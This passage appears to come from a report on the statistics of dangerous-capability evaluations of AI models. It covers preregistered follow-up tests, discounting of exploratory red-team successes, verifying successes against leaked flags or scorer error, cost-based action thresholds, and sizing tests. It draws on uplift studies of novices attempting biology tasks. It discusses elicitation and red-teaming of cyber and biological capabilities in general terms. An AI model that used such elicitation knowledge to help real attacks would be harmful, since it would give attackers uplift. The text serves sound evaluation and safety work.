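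The protocol guards against lucky results because it gives researchers only one chance to be lucky again. Testing the same model on new food diaries might have done this nearly as well. Using a new model helps more when a prompt exploits one model's quirks, because that prompt would keep working on the original model however many new diaries it was given.

Waiting for a newer model without filing a plan would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the filing date still gave a false result with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search could have found it. The protocol also does not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the original model did. Researchers who filed on a random day during the study would have waited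 a median of about ten days for a qualifying model.

#### Why another model cannot settle the claim

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually have to decide about one particular model. Testing the next model instead gives little evidence about whether the first is over the threshold, because different models have different success rates. If the next model succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, the first model's exploratory score might have been luck, or the next model might be worse at this kind of attack or more likely to refuse. If it succeeded in 20 of 40, it might be more capable than the first. The first model could also already be in use by the time the next one arrives.

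*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a result that depends on the model in this way. Fukui ran four preregistered studies with 1,584 simulations of AI agents interacting in groups, with some agents instructed to behave safely. In the first study, with 150 simulations, adding more of the instructed agents reduced harmful group behaviour by 1.8 standard deviations in English but increased it by 0.8 in Japanese, an increase Fukui calls "alignment backfire". The second study covered 16 languages with 1,174 simulations. Eight languages showed the expected reduction, and the other eight showed an increase or no effect.

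A later study of 80 simulations compared three model families. The benefit in English appeared in all of them, but Fukui found that the harm in Japanese was specific to one model. The first Japanese result may still reflect a true property of that model, or it may have been partly luck, as its p-value was 0.038. Only new simulations with the original model could separate the two explanations, and evaluators would have the same difficulty if they followed up a hacking result on a different model.

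The protocol also gives less protection when developers do the testing. The next model is unknown to outside researchers, but its developer may have been running it for months before release. A developer's plan would have to name a checkpoint the company has not yet trained, or another company's model.

Evaluators can still use the next model to check their methods. If a new scaffold or judge seems to raise scores by 15 points, a registered test on later models could show whether the gain is general and whether to adopt the new method in future evaluations. Evaluators would still need to test the original model on fresh tasks to decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

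### Weak elicitation and changes to the plan

A common objection to fixed plans is that they lock in the elicitation method evaluators had when they filed the plan. Suppose the planned prompt gives a success rate of 15%, and halfway through the test an expert finds one that gives 30%. The evaluators would declare a crossing only 24% of the time with the planned prompt, compared with 94% with the better one, which an attacker could also use. A fixed plan prevents evaluators from choosing a prompt for its lucky score, but it can also make them miss a dangerous capability.

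Evaluators will have less reason to change the prompt during the follow-up if they plan the search for a prompt as well as the test. The plan might allow an expert 20 hours with a set of practice tasks and specify that the follow-up will use whatever configuration scores best on them. The evaluators can file the plan before they know the final prompt, but they must freeze the prompt before anyone opens the confirmatory tasks.

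If someone finds a better prompt after the plan is fixed, the evaluators should still finish the planned runs and report them as planned. They can try the new prompt at the same time in separate runs, on other tasks, and label these as exploratory. If it looks much better, they can file a second plan and test it on fresh tasks. They therefore need to reserve some tasks from the beginning.

A second follow-up adds another chance of a false alarm, so the evaluators should account for it in the first plan. If the true rate is 15% with both prompts, requiring 9 successes in each test instead of 8 reduces the chance of at least one false alarm from 43% to 25%, about the same as for a single test that requires 8. If the true rate is 25% with both prompts, the two stricter tests together miss the capability 9% of the time, compared with 18% for the single test, but they take twice as many runs.

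Other changes are unavoidable, and evaluators need a rule for labelling them. Gringras published a log of nine differences between his registered plan for the main study and what he did, which shows the planned and actual methods side by side. For example, he had planned to allow 2,048 tokens of output with a scaffold, but a configuration error limited every response to 1,024. He also replaced the planned statistical model and added a sixth AI model. He eventually went back to the registered method for four of the nine differences.

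Gringras's most serious problem was in the plan itself. The items he had registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI, so following the plan exactly would not have measured agreement with the user. He registered new items in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison that did not involve safety.

For a dangerous-capability test, each entry in such a log should state what the plan said, what the evaluators did instead and why, and whether anyone had seen the scores before the change. If a server crashes and they repeat the affected runs without having seen any results, the runs can still count as confirmatory. If they loosen the scoring after seeing that the model has 7 successes, the new score is exploratory, even if the change is sensible. They should report the score under the original rule as the result of the planned test, with the revised score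 next to it.

The plan should not delay protective measures. If an exploratory run produces a working attack on a real system, the developer can restrict access to the model immediately, while the evaluators continue the planned runs to estimate how often it succeeds.

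## From weighed evidence to a decision

A developer that restricts a model after a single working attack only needs to know that the model can carry out the attack at all. One verified success establishes this, whatever the later runs show. The 40 planned runs in the running example test whether the model succeeds more than 20% of the time. How much to discount the exploratory round matters only for that question about the success rate.

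### What one success shows

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a completed task as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Later failures cannot lower that bound. Suppose the model had failed all 40 follow-up runs. A model with a true success rate of 2% would do so 45% of the time, so the failures would be little reason to doubt a verified success from the exploratory round. They would still be evidence that the success rate is no higher than about 7%, because a model with a higher rate would fail all 40 runs less than 5% of the time.

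Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the difference as a likelihood ratio. If a procedure wrongly reports a success from an incapable model 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. A failure barely changes the odds when successes are rare, because a capable model would probably have failed too.

The same success can be weak evidence about a rate. In one of Kaur's examples, a test of 520 prompts yields one harmful output. This result favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by a factor of only 1.5, but it favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 7, because a rate of 1% would usually have produced about five harmful outputs.

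Knowing that a capability exists may be enough for a decision, depending on how much an attacker loses when an attempt fails. An attacker who tests exploits on their own computer loses little by failing. With a 2% chance of success per independent attempt, they have a 95% chance of at least one success in 150 attempts. The success rate matters much more when the attacker has to break into a guarded network, because the first failure may get them caught.

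### Verifying a success

Existence claims avoid the winner's curse, but a long search can still turn up a false success. If evaluators make 200 exploratory runs and each has a 1% chance of a scoring error that looks like a success, the chance of at least one error is 87%. They therefore need to check each apparent success without relying on the original scorer.

Evaluators should first rule out leaked answers as the reason the model succeeded. The model may have memorised a published solution, found a flag that someone left exposed or used files from an earlier run. Evaluators can rebuild the target with a new flag and use the transcript to trace where the model got each piece of information. A memorised exploit still shows that the model can attack systems with that flaw, but not that it can find new flaws, so evaluators have to say which ability they are claiming.

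Human help also changes the claim a result supports. If a tester told the model which folder to search, the success shows what the model can do with an expert's help. That may be the right claim if the concern is a skilled attacker, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model. Evaluators should keep every message the tester sent and report the level of help with the result.

Evaluators can rule out scorer error by inspecting the target directly, for instance to confirm that the model created an administrator's account. Asking the model to repeat the whole attack is a poor check, because a model with a true success rate of 5% will fail 19 times in 20 even if its first success was real. If the model wrote a working exploit, evaluators can run it on a fresh target without involving the model again.

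One success cannot establish uplift, which is the increase in what people can do with a model compared with ordinary tools. A novice who succeeds with a model might have succeeded with a search engine. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They value red-teaming for finding "existence proofs" of dangerous capabilities, but measured uplift by comparing people who had the model with people who did not.

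### The cost-based action rule

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat for malaria even when the disease is not very probable, because untreated malaria can kill quickly. Before starting chemotherapy, they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* traces the formal rule for these decisions to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating.

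The same reasoning works for a model. Let *P* be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Acting on a model that is below it costs C(false alarm), and failing to act on one that is above it costs C(miss). The expected cost of acting is (1 − *P*) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of not acting is *P* × C(miss). Acting is therefore cheaper when

*P* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

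If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, evaluators should act when *P* is above one half. In the running example, the decision then depends on the discount weight, because *P* rises from 0.26 at a weight of 0 to 0.56 at a weight of 1. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 0.2, and evaluators should act at every weight from 0 to 1.

Evaluators may find it easier to ask how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for acting to be the better choice.

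| Treatment of the exploratory round | Act if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.8 times a false alarm |
| Half weight | 1.4 times |
| Ignored | 2.8 times |
| Hierarchical model, Beta(2, 18) prior | about 3 times |
| Data carving | about 3.5 times |

A developer that considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm can act without settling how to treat the exploratory round. That choice affects the decision only when the ratio is between about 0.8 and 3.5. But these figures use the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, except for the hierarchical model. With the more sceptical Beta(1, 9) prior and no borrowing from the exploratory round, acting is justified only if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. At a ratio of 4, acting is justified under that prior only if the exploratory round has a weight above about 0.4.

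#### Setting the two costs

C(miss) is the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm. If a safeguard would stop only half of the attacks, C(miss) is half the harm the attacks would do. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Limiting a model to a few staff for a week does little harm, so even a low probability of the dangerous capability may justify it, while the same evidence may be too weak to justify halting development.

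Nobody can measure precisely how bad each error would be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, with an explicit model of how a release leads to damage. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but acknowledges important quantitative uncertainties, and it finds that data on biological risks are even scarcer. A developer may therefore be able to say only that a miss is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm. In the running example, that range would be enough to decide under the flat prior.

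The choice of threshold can matter more than the discount weight. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing the evaluation, because disputes are more damaging once the results are in. Its example is a system that writes code to spread through a network and cause damage, with a threshold of 10% of attempts. If the threshold in the running example were 10%, the follow-up alone would give a probability of 0.89 that the model exceeds it. If acting needlessly and failing to act when needed were equally bad, the evaluators would act whatever the discount weight.

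The rule also treats a model at 21% as dangerous and one at 19% as safe, though attackers would hardly notice the difference. If harm instead grows in proportion to the success rate, expected harm depends on the average rate, which rises only from 16.7% to 21.2% as the weight goes from 0 to 1, so the choice of weight has a much smaller effect than the doubling of *P* suggests.

### Why a heavier discount is not always cautious

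In a drug trial, earlier data usually favour the drug, so discounting them makes approval harder and protects patients from a useless treatment. Discounting an exploratory finding of a dangerous capability, however, makes safeguards less likely. A statistician who calls the heavier discount "conservative" means that it guards against a false alarm, but a safety officer could easily think it guards against missing a real danger.

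When the exploratory result is reassuring, discounting it more heavily becomes the cautious choice. Suppose the model had succeeded in none of ten exploratory runs and then in 8 of 40 follow-up runs. The probability that its success rate exceeds 20% would be 0.28 with the exploratory round at full weight and 0.56 with that round ignored.

It is better for evaluators to express caution in how bad they consider a miss than to give an alarming finding full weight. In the running example, giving the finding full weight and treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad leads to the same decision as ignoring the exploratory round and treating a miss as three times as bad. The second approach leaves the reported probability as an estimate of what the model can do, so a regulator who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad can apply that ratio to the same probability. If the evaluators had raised the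 weight out of caution, the regulator would be counting the caution twice.

Correcting for selection also lowers the probability, but it makes the estimate more accurate. Evaluators who worry about misses should still make the correction and then use a lower cut-off for action.

### Three positions on the exploratory finding

#### Judging on the follow-up alone

The case for ignoring the exploratory round is strong when evaluators test many things. Suppose an institute tests ten models a year on 20 task families each, and the true success rate is 10% on every family. With a cut-off of 4 successes in 10 runs, two or three results a year would look alarming by chance. If the institute then required 8 successes in 40 follow-up runs before declaring that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have about one false alarm in ten years. Frequent false alarms would use up staff time and might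 make developers ignore the next warning. Judging on the follow-up alone also avoids arguments about how much weight to give the exploratory results.

Gupta and colleagues used a strict rule of this kind. They counted a difference as material uplift only if it covered at least 10% of the scale and was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. The effect also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch with the model and when they used it to improve existing plans. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases across the four domains, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. A developer acting on the expert ratings alone would have declared a problem in all four domains.

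In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety studies should not carry over the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a catastrophic capability is worse than a false alarm. They say studies should have at least 95% power and avoid strict corrections such as Bonferroni. In the running example, a conventional 5% test against a rate of 20% would require 13 successes in 40, and a model with a true rate of 30% would fall short 58% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for all 20 families would raise the requirement to 17 successes, and the same model would fall short 94% of the time.

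Requiring 95% certainty before acting makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Few people concerned about severe harm would accept that ratio if someone stated it openly. But evaluators can relax this standard and still judge on the follow-up alone, by requiring 8 successes instead of 13. The remaining objection to using only the follow-up is that it discards the exploratory information, but that loss is small near the threshold once evaluators allow for selection.

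#### Weighing everything with an explicit discount

Defenders of an explicit weight can reply that ignoring the exploratory round or pooling it in full also assigns it a weight, zero or one, though people rarely have to defend those choices. If evaluators publish their weight and the counts, outsiders can recalculate the result with a different weight. An explicit weight also suits cases where the rounds differ in known ways, since it seems reasonable to count a partly similar round only in part.

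However, a discount weight can look better founded than it is. In the running example, if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the decision depends on whether the weight is above about 0.8, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Discounting also leaves the selected score too high. Evaluators with a good log of the exploratory round should use carving or a hierarchical model to correct for the selection effect, and use the discount only for differences between the rounds. Without a log, they can still report the weight at which the decision would change.

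#### Acting until a follow-up clears the model

Supporters of this position start from the fact that a test that fails to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart describe how GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in its first published test. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A weak follow-up result could likewise reflect poor elicitation. Another of their papers, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes that regulators halt development if tests show a high enough probability of danger, or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result, such as adequate elicitation.

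Developers have taken precautions before the evidence was conclusive. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background make biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI took another such precaution when it restricted Astra in August 2026.

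The running example also supports early action. Under the hierarchical model with a Beta(2, 18) prior, the probability that the selected family exceeds 20% is 0.46 after the exploratory round alone, even allowing for the other families' low scores. A temporary restriction also does less harm than a permanent one, since after a false alarm it lasts only until the follow-up ends. After the follow-up, the probability under the same model is 0.25 and the restriction would have to stay indefinitely, so the argument for it is much weaker.

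Acting on an exploratory finding until a follow-up test clears the model works only if evaluators define which results would clear it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. Kaur adds that a negative result means little unless the test usually detects the capability in models that have it and seldom reports it in models that don't. If the test reports the capability in 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones, a negative result is 9 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. If it instead reports the capability in 85% of incapable models, a negative result is only 1.5 times as likely. Evaluators can estimate the detection rate for capable models by running the test on a model known to have the capability,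 but Kaur says that developers almost never report this rate.

For rare harms, there may be no feasible test that can clear the model. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and treats missing a dangerous capability as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from half that rate, the regulator would need 915 runs with no harmful output. For a rate of 0.01%, the regulator would need about 92,000. A rule that keeps restrictions until the model passes such a test would in practice make them permanent, so developers would need other evidence, such as proof that the safeguards work.

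A clean retest after a developer has changed the model is evidence about the changed model and does not refute the original finding. Following the radiological finding, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds. However, the score would probably have fallen somewhat even without these changes, through selection alone, because the retest followed a high score. Evaluators can separate the two explanations by retesting the unmodified model at the same time.

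### When more runs are worth their cost

Another follow-up is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. After 6 successes in 40 runs, the evaluators can work out how likely such a result is by averaging over the success rates that are still plausible. The table assumes 40 more runs under the same conditions. The last two columns show the most these runs are worth, as a share of the loss from a false alarm.

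| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Decision now | Chance of a change, weight 0 | Chance of a change, weight 0.5 | Value, weight 0 | Value, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Do not act | 19% | 37% | 7% | 16% |
| 4 times | Act | 52% | 28% | 33% | 14% |
| 100 times | Act | 3% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

With equal costs and no borrowing, for example, the evaluators would act if the new runs produced 10 or more successes, and the chance of that is 19%. The value is smaller than that chance because most results that change the decision leave the two options nearly equally good. At exactly 10 successes, the probability of exceeding the threshold would be only 0.54, so switching would bring little benefit.

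Suppose a wrong decision in either direction costs $10 million. Forty more runs would then be worth about $700,000 to evaluators who ignore the exploratory round. If the runs cost $80,000 and take three days, they are worthwhile as long as each day of delay costs less than about $200,000. The delay may cost less if the developer can release the model with temporary safeguards in the meantime.

When a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the extra runs are worth doing because they could show that the safeguards are unnecessary. Even 20 more runs with 3 successes would lower the probability from 0.26 to just under 0.2, the threshold for using the safeguards. When a miss is 100 times as bad, 40 more runs are too few. The evaluators would need a probability of about 1% to go without the safeguards, and at an observed success rate of 15%, reaching it would take roughly 350 runs in total.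 They should either plan a test of that size or accept the safeguards and spend the money on something else.

#### Sizing the test

Planning the follow-up around the exploratory score is a natural mistake that can leave evaluators with too few runs. For an 80% chance of showing that the true rate is above 20% with a conventional 5% test, they need 35 runs if the true rate is 40%, about 115 if it is 30%, and more than 400 if it is 25%. If they plan for 40% and the true rate is 30%, their 35 runs give them only a 35% chance of showing that it is above 20%.

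The winner's curse inflates the exploratory score, so it can also lead to a follow-up test that is too small to detect the real, weaker capability. The failure to detect it then looks like evidence that the capability is absent.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning a test to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, whatever the earlier data showed. If a true rate of 30% would concern evaluators, the test needs about 200 runs to detect it with 95% power. For claims of safety, Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests, which show whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. This is a stronger requirement than finding no significant difference.

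The planned number should be the number of independent runs. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each adjusted to the previous answer, as one trial. Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than new tasks. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between those attempts. With four attempts at each of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 runs count as 16 independent runs.

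### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A large trial from 2025 shows how hard it can be to choose a test's sample size and interpret a null result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

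Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

These results show that some novices can complete the three tasks in an equipped laboratory, with or without AI. They do not establish uplift from AI, because more people succeeded in the control group. If the researchers had tested only ten people without AI, they would have had about an even chance of seeing no successes. A single success with AI might then have looked like a new capability.

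The main result is also weak evidence that AI made no difference. Its interval includes a fall of three-quarters in the success rate and an increase of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, and they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the success rate observed in the internet group, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The planning figures came from expert advice and pilot testing rather than a selected score, but assuming a large effect caused the same problem.

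Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This analysis uses more of the data, but they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and it concerns an average task rather than the full sequence. Several versions of the model gave broadly consistent pooled estimates, so the result is less likely to depend on one arbitrary choice. However, it is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same participants.

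Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks, but the steps follow one another, so they are far from 22 independent pieces of evidence. Among participants who attended regularly, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.025). This was one of several comparisons, and the difference was not significant when all participants were included.

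How a policymaker should act on the estimate depends on the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example, and both intervals exclude it. If the threshold were a doubling, the pooled estimate would imply a roughly 13% probability that the effect on a typical task exceeds it. Under the cost-based rule, that would justify action if a miss is at least about seven times as bad as a false alarm. A policymaker who looked only at the lack of a significant difference would not see this.

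These probabilities apply to novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools could help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models had contributed to many failures. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA fragments. Only 29 had used the right fragments and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

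AI had a much larger effect on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Those tasks do not require steady hands or practice with cells, so the figure does not contradict the laboratory trial.

A developer assessing a 2026 model could use the laboratory trial as earlier data, but the model has changed since then, probably in ways that make it more helpful. Because the trial's main result was reassuring, giving it little weight would be the cautious choice here.
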